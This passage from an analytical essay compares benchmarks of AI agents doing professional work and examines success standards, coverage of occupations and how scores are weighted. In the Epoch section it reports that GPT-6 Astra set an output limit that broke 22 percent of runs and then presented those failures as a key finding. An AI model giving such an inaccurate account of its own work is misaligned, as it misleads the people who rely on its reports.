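Hu and colleagues also tested how agents handle tool failures and missing data. When tools failed with an error message, the average pass rate fell from 67.5 to 62.6 percent. When the simulator silently left out part of the data, the rate fell to 53.4 percent, because the agents had to notice the problem themselves. Most of the other suites give agents files that don't change, so they provide little evidence about this ability.

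### Work that somebody in particular wants done

*JobBench* used a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would like an AI system to take over each duty in their job. It kept occupations with an average above 3 and ranked them by total wages, so economic value still plays a part in the selection, although the paper objects to that criterion. Half of the tasks are in an easier set.

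Reporters, for example, most wanted to hand over fact-checking. In the JobBench task for reporters, the system gets several years of water-quality data and federal guidance. It has to work out where pollution exceeded the limits, identify the communities at high risk and prepare material for a story. GDPval's reporter task starts later, with sources already assembled. Files in a JobBench task may also contradict each other, so the system may have to decide which to believe.

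Each JobBench task has about 36 yes-or-no criteria on average. The designers group them into chains that follow an expert's reasoning, and a chain earns its points only if every criterion in it passes:

task score = (weight of the fully passed chains) ÷ (weight of all the chains)

A system that reaches the right figure by a wrong method gets no credit for that chain. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code had the highest average score on the harder half of the tasks, 45.9 percent, and GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 42.7 percent. A cheap AI judge graded the tasks, and its scores were within 0.7 percent of those from a stronger AI judge, but this comparison would not reveal a bias that both judges share.

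Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, also reject sampling by share of the economy, but for a commercial reason. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, and they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from the few fields where the best models pay for themselves. Their suite has 206 tasks from 14 specialist companies in 11 fields:

- chip design, hardware design and materials science
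- software engineering, cybersecurity and biology
- finance, law and quantitative trading
- alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI)

They leave out government, real estate and insurance, which belong to some of the largest sectors in GDPval.

When GDPx came out at the start of November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12 percent, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Later that month, the new models GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Opus 5.5 with 19.3 and 16.4 percent, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026).

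Some GDPx scores understate what the models can do because developers' safety classifiers, which are filters that block certain requests, sometimes stop a model from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. A blocked task lowers the score just as a failed one does. Google's Gemini 4 Neon is the best model in biology, probably because its rivals refuse more often, as Kan and colleagues note. They also publish a ranking without those three fields. The full ranking makes sense for customers, since a refusal is about as useless to them as a failure, but neither ranking is enough to show what a system could do if somebody removed the filters.

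Epoch AI tested models on its own work, the narrowest scope of any suite here. In February 2026, one of its researchers tried to hand over his job to AI, and it failed every task. The organisation then gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Eleven tasks at one research group can't represent an occupation, let alone an economy. But the graders know what they would accept from a colleague, while a grader who has never met the client is less likely to know what that client would accept.

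*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the rubric items that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work, but that their work on every task would still have been rejected or sent back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the newer models tested in November met the standard for employees either.

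### One floor plan under four standards

Between them, these suites and GDPval use four main success standards:

- Preferred or tied: the score is GDPval's win-or-tie rate against a professional's work.
- Acceptable to a client: the score is the share of projects in which the output meets the brief as well as the professional's does and a reasonable client would accept it. This is the Remote Labor Index's standard.
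- Every check passed: the score is the share of tasks in which the output passes all its checks, as in Agents' Last Exam. OccuBench also gives each task a pass or a fail.
- Share of rubric points: the score for a task is the points earned divided by the points available, and the suite's score is the average over tasks. Epoch AI uses this standard, and JobBench uses it with all-or-nothing chains.

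A client might send the measurements of a flat and ask for a floor plan that has to be right in ten respects. The system might get nine right but draw the bathroom 20 centimetres too narrow.

Under the "preferred or tied" standard, the result depends on the professional's plan and on whether the experts notice the mistake. If the professional's plan is correct and just as clear, an expert who checks the bathroom will choose it, and the system gets no credit. If the professional's plan is correct but hard to read, some experts may prefer the system's. If two of three do, the system would score 67 percent.

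A reasonable client would probably reject the plan, because a bath ordered from it might not fit, so the plan scores 0 under the client standard. If the only mistake had been a missing north arrow, evaluators might well have accepted the plan and given it full marks. Under the "every check passed" standard, the plan scores 0 in both cases.

The plan fails only the rubric item for the bathroom's width, so it scores 90 percent if all ten items are weighted equally. If the width counts three times as much as each of the other items, the plan scores 9 out of 12, or 75 percent. Under JobBench's method, if the ten items form one chain of four and two chains of three, and the width belongs to the chain of four, the plan loses all four points and scores 60 percent.

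Over a whole suite, the gap between rubric points and full passes depends on how errors are spread across tasks. Suppose each task has ten checks and a system gets 90 percent of all checks right, earning 90 percent of rubric points. If each output contains exactly one error, the system fully passes no tasks. If errors fall independently and at random, it passes about 35 percent, because 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. If all the errors are in one tenth of the outputs, it passes 90 percent. When errors are random, the pass rate falls as the number of checks per task rises. With 36 checks, which is about JobBench's average, it would be only about 2 percent.

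Developers can use rubric points to track progress before a system can finish a whole task. The points are much less useful for deciding whether to let a system work unchecked, because one wrong measurement can ruin an otherwise correct plan. Whether the system passes every check is a better guide to that decision, provided the checks cover the errors that matter and don't fail good work for trivial ones.

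### How much the test changes the score

GPT-5.5 has results on four suites with very different designs. It won or tied 84.9 percent of its comparisons on GDPval, and scored 42.7 percent on JobBench, 26.2 percent on Agents' Last Exam and 6.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index. Sun and colleagues, the Center for AI Safety and JobBench's designers all ran the model in Codex, though with different tools and limits. JobBench allowed an hour per task and the Remote Labor Index up to 24 hours, so lack of time can't explain why the Remote Labor Index score is the lowest.

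A difference in success standards alone could produce a gap this large. Hong and colleagues credited the leading models' outputs with 65 percent of the rubric items but would have accepted none of the same outputs without changes.

Results also depend on who applies the standard. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and calibrated it on older models, whose work human evaluators had accepted 3.3 percent of the time. When the judge assessed newer models, it accepted far too much of their work. It accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.3 percent for human evaluators, and 18.8 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3 percent.

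One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how an AI judge can go wrong. The client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom, and GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking one made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look around, which AI systems are still weak at. Even so, the judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for tracking relative progress.

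Difficulty accounts for another large part of the differences, and designers have a lot of control over it. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 scored 26.2 percent overall and 8.6 percent on the hardest tier, with the same kind of grading. Several teams also used AI systems' own results to choose their tasks:

- *JobBench* keeps a task only if the agents that tried it had, between them, passed more than 90 percent of its rubric. No task is therefore far beyond current systems as a group, even if no single agent does well on it.
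- Hu and colleagues removed tasks that agents always solved or never solved, and then chose the hardest version of each remaining task.
- Kan and colleagues discuss what it takes to write tasks that the best models solve less than 20 percent of the time, so low scores on GDPx are partly by design.
- Hong and colleagues dropped a simple charting task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. With that task included, the average would probably have been higher.

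Project length is a less convincing explanation for the lower scores on the Remote Labor Index. Its median project took a person more than twice as long as the median public task in GDPval, but the Center for AI Safety found that models do no worse on the index's longer projects than on its shorter ones.

The choice of fields probably affects scores somewhat less than the standard of success or the difficulty of the tasks. On JobBench, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.2 percent in arts and media occupations and 38.8 percent in management. On OccuBench, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77 percent of transport tasks and 53 percent of commerce tasks. These differences of about 25 points are large, but much smaller than GPT-5.5's gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. They may not be caused by the fields themselves, because the people who wrote the management tasks may have written harder ones.

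To separate these causes properly, graders would have to apply every standard to the same outputs. Until someone does that, it makes little sense to rank scores from different suites against each other. The best score on JobBench is 45.9 percent, but this is a share of points, and a system could reach it without finishing a single task. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, 41.3 percent, is the share of projects that evaluators accepted, and it comes from a model released months later. The gap between the two scores therefore doesn't show that AI is slightly better at the work in JobBench.

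Two systems may even rank in a different order on another suite. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code beat GPT-5.5 in Codex on JobBench, but it passed none of the tasks in the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam, where GPT-5.5 passed 8.6 percent. Readers can compare results within a row of the table below as new models arrive, but not between rows.

| Suite | Sampling frame | Form of task | Success standard | Newest results |
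|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Mainly Upwork's job categories | Past freelance projects, from brief to finished files | Acceptable to a client and at least as good as the professional's work | 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Federal occupations, grouped into 55 mainly digital subfields | Professionals' past projects, redone on a virtual machine | Every check passed | GPT-5.5: 26.2% of all tasks and 8.6% of the hardest tier; average across agents on the hardest tier below 1% (mid-2026) |
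| JobBench | 35 occupations with duties that workers want to delegate | Analysis and documents based on files that may conflict | Share of rubric points, in all-or-nothing chains | 45.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 (May 2026) |
| OccuBench | 100 job scenarios in 65 specialised domains | Tool use in a workplace that a language model simulates | Pass or fail against a rubric | 79.6% for GPT-5.2 (April 2026) |
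| Epoch Automation Reports | Epoch AI's own work | 11 tasks, including graphics and research | Share of rubric points | 65% for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (October 2026); no model met the employee standard (November 2026) |
| GDPx | 11 fields where SemiAnalysis expects the best models to be most valuable | Specialist tasks from 14 companies | Pass or fail by default in finance and law | 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) |

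## How much of human work the suites cover

A score applies at most to the kinds of work that the suite includes, so readers also need to know how much of human work that is. Coverage expresses this as a fraction:

coverage = (units of the taxonomy with at least *m* test tasks) ÷ (all units in the taxonomy)

A unit can be a job family, an occupation, a single O\*NET task or a work activity. The minimum, *m*, is the number of test tasks a unit needs before it counts as covered. Both choices greatly affect the coverage figure. GDPval includes 44 occupations, or 4.8 percent of the 923 for which O\*NET collects data. If the unit is the job family, its coverage is 47.8 percent.

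### Mapping 43 benchmarks onto O\*NET

The higher figure comes from Wang and colleagues, who gave GPT-5 the text of each test task and a list of all the branches of the taxonomy, then asked which ones applied. About 77 percent of the tasks mapped to more than one job family, and nearly a third involved four or more skills, their term for O\*NET's work activities.

The 43 benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks, but GPT-5 mapped only 10,288 of them. Many benchmarks repeat one kind of task with small changes, so Wang and colleagues drew tasks in batches of five and stopped when new batches added almost no coverage. They used 300 of the 16,833 tasks in WorkArena, a test of routine office software. For the Remote Labor Index they had only nine of the 240 projects, so their figures for that suite are weak evidence about the whole.

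The paper gives two accounts of the human check of this mapping. According to the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 examples, with agreement of 90.9 percent for job families and 89.3 percent for skills. According to the appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 examples from each benchmark and agreed with GPT-5's answers 92 and 93 percent of the time. In both accounts, people disputed roughly one mapping in ten. The true rate of disagreement may be higher, because the students graded GPT-5's answers instead of first mapping the tasks themselves. Some disputes also have no right answer. For example, a task to build a music recommendation system belongs to media by its subject and to computing by the work involved.

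The mapped tasks fell overwhelmingly in computer and mathematical work. Wang and colleagues estimate that management work is 88 percent digital, but it received only 1.4 percent of the examples. Legal work is 70 percent digital and received 0.3 percent, and architecture and engineering is 71 percent digital and received 0.7 percent. The shares of examples are out of 19,179, so legal work would have about 60. That total exceeds the number of tasks mapped, probably because a task counts once for every family it maps to. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to convenience, since benchmarks are easier to build where instructions are clear and a program can check the result.

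### What the 47.8 percent counts

Wang and colleagues define coverage as the share of "paths" that test tasks reach, where a path runs from the top of the taxonomy through a job family and an occupation down to one line of a job description. But their results can't be shares of full paths. The taxonomy has 5,806 such lines that involve computer use, so to match its reported coverage, GDPval's 220 public tasks would have to reach almost 2,800 of them, or about 13 lines per task.

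The paper's domain figures are consistent with a count of job families, since O\*NET has 23 families and every domain figure is a multiple of 1/23. GDPval's 47.8 percent corresponds to 11 families, and the 56.5 percent for all the benchmarks together corresponds to 13. Nearly all the skill figures are multiples of 1/41, which matches O\*NET's 41 general activities. GDPval covers 24 activities (58.5 percent), and the benchmarks together cover 35 (85.4 percent). Three benchmarks have skill figures in ninths, apparently because their skills were counted at a coarser level, so those figures aren't comparable with the rest.

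When coverage is counted by job family and the minimum is one task, a single trivial task or a single mistake by GPT-5 is enough to count every occupation in the family as covered. This produces some odd rankings. GAIA, a test for general-purpose AI assistants, ties with GDPval at 11 families. Behavior-1K, which has simulated robots do everyday activities such as household chores, covers nine families with 50 tasks, while TheAgentCompany, which simulates a company, covers seven with 175.

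Coverage is even easier to achieve when it is measured by skills. Every job involves getting information, so any test task that has an agent look something up covers that activity for the whole economy. Most O\*NET activities also don't specify whether the work is digital or physical. Wang and colleagues note that digital benchmarks can therefore reach broad skill coverage while barely testing the physical forms of the same activities.

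They also find that benchmarks concentrate on two activities, getting information and working with computers, which they say account for only 3.1 and 2.4 percent of employment. The calculation multiplies employment in each occupation by the importance of each activity, and the percentages appear to divide the total among all 41 activities, so they aren't the shares of workers who do each one. An average activity would then get 2.4 percent, which puts getting information above average. The two activities therefore aren't rare, though benchmark effort is still lopsided and very little of it goes to interaction with other people.

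### Raising the minimum

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* uses a stricter rule. A language model tags each test prompt with every O\*NET task the prompt seems to match, and a task counts as covered if it has at least five prompts. An occupation counts as covered if it has at least one covered task, and a family if it has at least one covered occupation. The prompts come from 29 benchmarks that test agents on realistic work and that the best models haven't mastered.

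By this rule, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks (4.9 percent), 208 of 923 occupations (23 percent) and 16 of 22 job families (73 percent). The 22 families exclude the military, which is the 23rd. Coverage is highest in computing and mathematics, at 29 of 36 occupations, and drops to 21 of 56 in management and 9 of 62 in education. In ten families combined, mostly manual or in-person work such as construction and food preparation, the benchmarks cover only 15 of 382 occupations.

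Even covered occupations are mostly untested. Occupations average about 20 tasks each in O\*NET, but covered occupations average between four and five that reach the minimum.

Mercor also found that a task is more likely to be covered if its occupation has a large wage bill. The benchmarks cover many of lawyers' tasks but hardly any done by legal secretaries or court clerks, whose work is about as exposed to AI.

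The set of 29 benchmarks covers more job families than the set of 43, even with a minimum of five instead of one, probably because Mercor capped the number of benchmarks per family to get a wider spread. Its tagging model may also apply tags more liberally. Coverage figures from different mappers are therefore no easier to compare than scores from different suites.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) is an extreme case of how much coverage depends on the minimum number of examples required per task. The study used GPT-4 to find O\*NET tasks where a language model could save at least a tenth of the time, then collected 12,078 written examples of 6,648 such tasks. Several models attempted each example, and evaluators were asked how a manager would rate the answers. The study covers 35 percent of all O\*NET tasks if the minimum is one example, but none if it is five, because no task has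 more than two.

The right minimum number of examples per task depends on the claim. To estimate an average over the whole economy, it makes sense to use a few examples of each of many tasks, because many examples of one task add less information. For a claim about a particular task, five examples are still very few, since a system that succeeds 55 percent of the time would pass all five about one time in 20.

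| Test tasks | Unit | Minimum | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval's public tasks, as mapped by Wang and colleagues | Job families | 1 | 11 of 23 (47.8%) |
| 43 agent benchmarks, same mapping | Job families | 1 | 13 of 23 (56.5%) |
| 43 agent benchmarks, same mapping | General work activities | 1 | 35 of 41 (85.4%) |
| 29 agent benchmarks, as mapped by Mercor | Job families | 5 | 16 of 22 (73%) |
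| 29 agent benchmarks, same mapping | Occupations | 5 | 208 of 923 (23%) |
| 29 agent benchmarks, same mapping | O\*NET tasks | 5 | 924 of 18,797 (4.9%) |
| *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* | O\*NET tasks | 1 | 6,648 of 18,796 (35%) |
| *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* | O\*NET tasks | 5 | None |

Mercor has a commercial interest in low coverage figures, because it sells training data and evaluations to AI developers and other companies and could offer to fill any gap it finds. In November 2026 it raised $750 million to expand this business, as its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). Some of the 29 benchmarks are also its own. But the company acknowledges the main weakness of its count, that any incomplete list of benchmarks makes coverage look lower than it is, and calls the results provisional.

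### Jobs covered only by their paperwork

A suite could cover massage therapists without testing any massage. The occupation's O\*NET tasks include developing treatment plans, keeping treatment records and referring clients to other therapists, and a test maker could write document-based tests for all of these. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating time spent on work tasks* that tasks like these make up 44 percent of the occupation's tasks by the weighting that Eloundou and colleagues used, but only 16 percent of its working time.

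They calculate the share of time spent on a task from how often a worker does it, *f*, and how long it takes each time, *d*:

time share = (*f* × *d* for the task) ÷ (sum of *f* × *d* over all the job's tasks)

A massage therapist who gives five one-hour massages a day and spends five minutes on records after each does both tasks equally often, but record-keeping takes only 25 of the 325 minutes, or about 8 percent.

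O\*NET's surveys record how often workers do each task but not how long it takes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore used a language model to pick the longer task in each of many pairs, then solved for durations that fit the resulting ranking and add up to a normal working day. More than one set of durations usually fits, so they also examined the range of possible solutions and collected data from workers in several occupations.

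Mercor combined these time shares with its own map and concluded that Americans spend about 90 percent of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. The remaining 10 percent of hours is about twice the share of tasks covered, which makes sense if benchmarks favour large occupations. The 90 percent includes cleaning, driving, cooking and other physical work that no test of digital agents could cover. A figure for digital work alone would better show what these benchmarks miss, and would presumably be well below 90 percent.

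Adding more test tasks doesn't broaden a suite's coverage if they are all of the same kind. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) has 117 items for purchasing coordinators, which would easily pass a minimum of five, but they involve only one of the ten intermediate work activities relevant to the job. Its 114 items for economists cover two of ten. Counting the activities covered within each occupation reveals gaps that an item count misses.

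### Coverage without representativeness

A suite is representative if its tasks resemble the work people do in kind, difficulty and proportion. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish relevance from representativeness. Mapping a task to an occupation shows that the task is relevant, but many benchmark tasks simplify the work by leaving out context or steps. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, recommends building a dataset that is representative of the task a benchmark is meant to measure.

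Coverage and representativeness can conflict. A suite with one easy task from every job family would cover all the families but represent work very poorly. A random sample of 220 tasks from all the work done in the country would be representative, but it could include at most 220 of the 923 occupations, and probably far fewer, because large occupations would come up repeatedly. The Remote Labor Index is closer to the random sample, since its projects are about as long as typical Upwork jobs.

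The taxonomy is also incomplete. In *TaskNet*, Wang, Haupt and colleagues (2026) built new task lists for six occupations from interviews with workers. Nordqvist (2026), in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, reports that 132 interviews led to 202 task statements, of which 79 had no counterpart in O\*NET and 58 refined an existing entry. The researchers then checked both sets of lists against reports from workers whose interviews they had not used. O\*NET's lists included 79 percent of the tasks these workers mentioned, and the new lists included 89 percent. A suite that covered every O\*NET task in the six occupations could still miss about a fifth of the tasks their workers report. Six occupations are too few to show whether the gap is the same in other occupations.

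Coverage also doesn't measure competence, and on Mercor's map it can fall as models improve. The map leaves out benchmarks that the best models have mastered, so when models get good enough at one of its 29 benchmarks, removing it could turn covered occupations blank. A blank occupation may therefore be one that nobody has tested or one where agents already pass the available tests.

### Occupations or skills as the unit

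Testing every occupation is expensive, which makes testing skills instead appealing. Five prompts for each of O\*NET's 18,797 tasks would add up to almost 94,000 if each prompt tested only one task. An accountant and a hospital administrator both analyse spreadsheets, so one test of that skill might cover both.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) groups 2,131 tasks from 287 occupations by skill and creates representative test tasks for each group. Depending on the skill, the occupations whose requirements these test tasks represent account for 70.1 to 95.2 percent of employment in all occupations that use that skill. No suite organised by occupation comes close to this coverage.

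The figures depend on the assumption that a system with a skill in one occupation has it in others. But as with the casino cashiers and online merchants, one label can cover very different work. "Getting information" includes both finding a deadline in a contract and finding out from a frightened patient what hurts. A plain count of skills leaves out these differences, along with differences in stakes and working context. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), an index of how exposed occupations are to AI, adds such context to each O\*NET task, including how often the job involves face-to-face discussion, how important it is to be exact, and how much responsibility the worker has for other people's safety.

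Using language models to label tasks may make the problem worse. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared a national survey of workers with measures based on records of AI chats. They found that the chat-based measures tend to put too many conversations into generic activities that span many occupations. If a model labels test tasks the same way, a suite will appear to cover skills across the economy when it has tested them in only a few jobs.

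Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, propose a unit between occupations and component skills. They consider occupations too broad, because a score for "healthcare" may come from a small part of what health workers do. They consider skills such as retrieval too narrow, because someone investigating a fraud has to retrieve documents but also select evidence, reconstruct what happened and record the basis for the finding. They used O\*NET's task statements to derive 18 activities at this level, including investigation, advising, inspection and troubleshooting. They also want test makers to separate the activities a task requires from those that appear only in its background story, which would remove some of the superficial coverage that automatic mapping produces.

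There are only 18 activities, though, so a suite could soon cover all of them and still miss most occupations. The activities also differ greatly in size, since analysis accounts for 1,732 O\*NET task statements and rule enforcement for 30. Hua and colleagues removed manual and routine clerical work before they began, so even a suite that covered all 18 activities would not cover all human work.

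A better count might combine activities with job families. The 41 general activities and 22 civilian families give 902 combinations, which is few enough to test, and some of them hardly exist in practice. A suite that had agents get information only from contracts would then no longer count as testing whether they can get it from patients.

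## How to weight occupations and combine their scores

Even a suite with excellent coverage produces a separate score for each occupation. To get a single breadth score, evaluators must choose how much weight to give each occupation and, separately, which rule to use to combine the scores. Either choice can change the result a lot.

Here is an invented example with three occupations. The score is the share of test tasks on which an AI system meets the success standard.

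| Occupation | Workers | Mean pay | Wage bill | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | $140,000 | $140 billion | 0.8 |
| B | 3 million | $50,000 | $150 billion | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 million | $120,000 | $60 billion | 0.1 |

Let *s*ᵢ be the score in occupation *i* and *w*ᵢ its weight, with weights that add up to 1. Four common rules are:

weighted mean = sum of *w*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ

geometric mean = product of all the *s*ᵢ, each raised to the power *w*ᵢ

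minimum = the lowest *s*ᵢ

share above a threshold = sum of *w*ᵢ over the occupations where *s*ᵢ is at least *t*

With equal weights, the geometric mean of three scores is the cube root of their product. The next table shows the results of each rule with three sets of weights.

| Rule | Equal weights | Employment weights | Wage-bill weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
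| Geometric mean | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Share scoring at least 0.5 | 33% | 22% | 40% |
| Share scoring at least 0.4 | 67% | 89% | 83% |

### What each rule assumes

The weighted mean lets success in one occupation make up for failure in another. With equal weights, a gain of 0.1 in A raises it as much as a gain of 0.1 in C. The geometric mean responds to proportional changes, so the same gain raises it more in a weak occupation than in a strong one. Raising C from 0.1 to 0.2 lifts the geometric mean from 0.32 to 0.40, while raising A from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts it only to 0.33. If any occupation scores zero, the geometric mean is zero too. The minimum allows no compensation, because only an improvement in C, the weakest occupation, can raise it.

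A share above a threshold misses any progress that doesn't cross it. If a system improved from 0.1 to 0.35 in occupation C, neither of the bottom two rows would change. The threshold can also matter more than the weights. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 adds occupation B, which raises the share of workers from 22 to 89 percent.

The right rule depends on how the kinds of work fit together. If an employer uses the system in three separate departments, good work in A is useful even if the system can't do C, so a mean makes sense. But if a project needs one task from each occupation and successes are independent, the system completes the project 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 3.2 percent of the time. The geometric mean of 0.32 is the constant success rate that would give the same result over three steps. The minimum is an upper limit on the project's success rate, since the project can't succeed more often than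 its least reliable step. The geometric mean and the minimum are both too pessimistic if the system can retry a failed step or get help with it.

### Ten abilities at ten percent each

Researchers have also argued over these two choices when measuring general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated person. It takes ten abilities from a theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and weights each at 10 percent. GPT-4 scored 27 percent overall and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience.

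Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to prioritise breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable. They warn that a system could score 90 percent despite the severe handicap of having no long-term memory storage, so they recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

Reynolds (*From Checklists to Clusters*, 2025) objects that equal weights are not neutral, because they imply a strong claim that all abilities matter equally. He proposes weights based on how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in people and how far other abilities depend on it. His illustrative weights range from 14 percent for reasoning to 6 percent for speed. Applied to GPT-5's published scores, they raise its total from 57 to 64 percent. This is odd, since much of his argument is that a system without lasting memory lacks something essential. Memory storage gets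 a weight of only 7 percent, so a zero there lowers the total less than it does under equal weights. He does recommend reporting both totals and showing how the weighted total changes with its assumptions.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the equal weights and changes the rule. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

generalised mean = (average of *s*ᵢ to the power *p*) to the power 1/*p*

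At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. GPT-5, whose ordinary mean he puts at 58 percent, drops to 16 percent under the geometric mean.

GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 percent depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scored zero on memory, which would make the mean zero, so he replaces zeros with 10⁻⁶. A floor of 1 percent would have given about 39 percent. His preferred summary, which averages the results for *p* from −1 to 1, uses the same floor and gives 24 percent for GPT-5 and 7 percent for GPT-4. Geometric means across occupations will have the same problem, since zeros are common when an occupation has only a few tasks.

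Fourati's case for a strict rule is also stronger for abilities than for occupations. Most tasks use reasoning and memory together, so a serious weakness in one limits the other, whereas a system that does a concierge's work badly may still do an engineer's work well.

### Which occupations should count most

Weighting occupations equally requires no economic data and stops a few large occupations from deciding the result. But each field's share of the score then depends on how finely the federal taxonomy divides its work. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, sorts GDPval's 44 occupations into 13 categories. Eight occupations are in sales and one, software developers, is in computing, so equal weights give sales 18 percent of the score and computing 2 percent.

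Employment weights count every worker once. They suit questions about people, such as what share of the workforce does work that the system could do acceptably. Large, low-paid occupations dominate, as B does in the example, where it has two thirds of the weight. The federal figures also count a part-time job the same as a full-time one.

Wage-bill weights suit questions about money because they measure how much employers pay for the kinds of work the system can do. In the example, occupation A has 22 percent of the workers but 40 percent of the wage-bill weight. An investor estimating the market for automation would probably want these weights. They make less sense for someone who cares about how many people AI will affect.

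Weights could also come from what people already use AI for. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) started with a public dataset of 1.67 million English conversations between people and versions of ChatGPT. They used a language model to pick out the 789,768 conversations related to work, then matched each to up to three O\*NET tasks. Compared with the US economy, the conversations are more concentrated in the arts, business and finance, computing, mathematics and science. Among office jobs, legal work appears least.

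Usage weights would give today's users a fair idea of what to expect. But they are circular as a measure of breadth, because people stop asking for help with work that AI does badly, and those occupations then lose weight. The weights also depend on whose conversations the researchers have. The arts get the greatest weight in Somerstep and colleagues' index, while computing came first in an earlier one built from conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The public dataset behind the newer index includes conversations with models as old as GPT-3.5. Protective services, the group that includes police officers and firefighters, get a surprisingly high weight because the matching process assigned translation requests to that group. Somerstep and colleagues use the index to help choose nine occupations for testing an agent, not to weight scores.

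*JobBench* uses workers' wishes to choose its occupations, and these wishes could serve as weights too. The score would then show how much unwanted work a system can take over. It would be a poor measure of general capability, because people may want to keep work that a system does well.

The most direct approach for an autonomy risk assessment is to weight each occupation by its relevance to the risk. Nursing might then count for almost nothing and penetration testing for a lot. No statistical agency publishes such weights, so an assessor has to describe how the harm could happen and judge which skills it would take. An agent may also be dangerous without a high total score. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after general intelligence, including AI that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks and AI that can acquire resources and defend its own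 existence.

### The weights that suites use

Many suites have weights that nobody chose explicitly. If a suite averages over all its tasks, each occupation's weight is its share of the tasks. GDPval has the same number of tasks for each occupation, so its occupations get equal weights. The Remote Labor Index's automation rate counts every project once, whether a client paid $50 or $10,000 for it. Pooling the 43 benchmarks that Wang and colleagues mapped would give legal work about 0.3 percent of the weight.

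Some suites do state their weights. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a suite of long tasks in office software, has two such scores:

time-weighted score = sum of (human hours for the task × task score)

price-weighted score = sum of (estimated price of the task × task score)

Suppose a system completes nine one-hour tasks and fails one that takes 31 hours. It has completed 90 percent of the tasks but only 9 of the 40 hours of work, or 22.5 percent. Scores that sum hours or prices also grow as the suite gets longer, so comparing suites would require dividing each score by its suite's total hours or total price. According to *JobBench*, $OneMillion-Bench prices each of its 400 tasks by multiplying the hours a senior expert would need by the market wage.

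Weights can also apply within a task. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for professional work, describes PRBench, a benchmark that weights each grading criterion from −10 to 10 so that harmful or unwanted content lowers the score. Two suites could both report a "weighted score" when one weights criteria and the other weights occupations. The survey therefore recommends that test makers state where their weights come from, at what level they apply and how they are scaled.

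### How much the weights change a score

Weights have sometimes changed scores less than one might expect from the arguments about them. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) tested 15 models on 480 multiple-choice questions about professional knowledge in 116 occupations. Weighting occupations by wage bill raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 62.4 to 66.8 percent, GPT-5.4 from 60.3 to 64.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 58.7 to 63.4, without changing their order.

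This is a fairly weak test, though, because the "unweighted" average already included some wage weighting. Krishnan and colleagues had allocated the questions to broad groups of occupations in proportion to each group's wage bill, and then done some rebalancing.

GDPval allows a better test. Zeinali and colleagues ran several models on its 220 public tasks and weighted the results by GDP and employment:

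occupation's weight = sector's share of GDP × (employment in the occupation ÷ employment in all the tested occupations in that sector)

They rescaled the GDP shares of the nine sectors to add up to 1. They avoided wage-bill weights because their main measure already values each successful task at the expert's hours multiplied by the hourly wage, so those weights would have counted wages twice.

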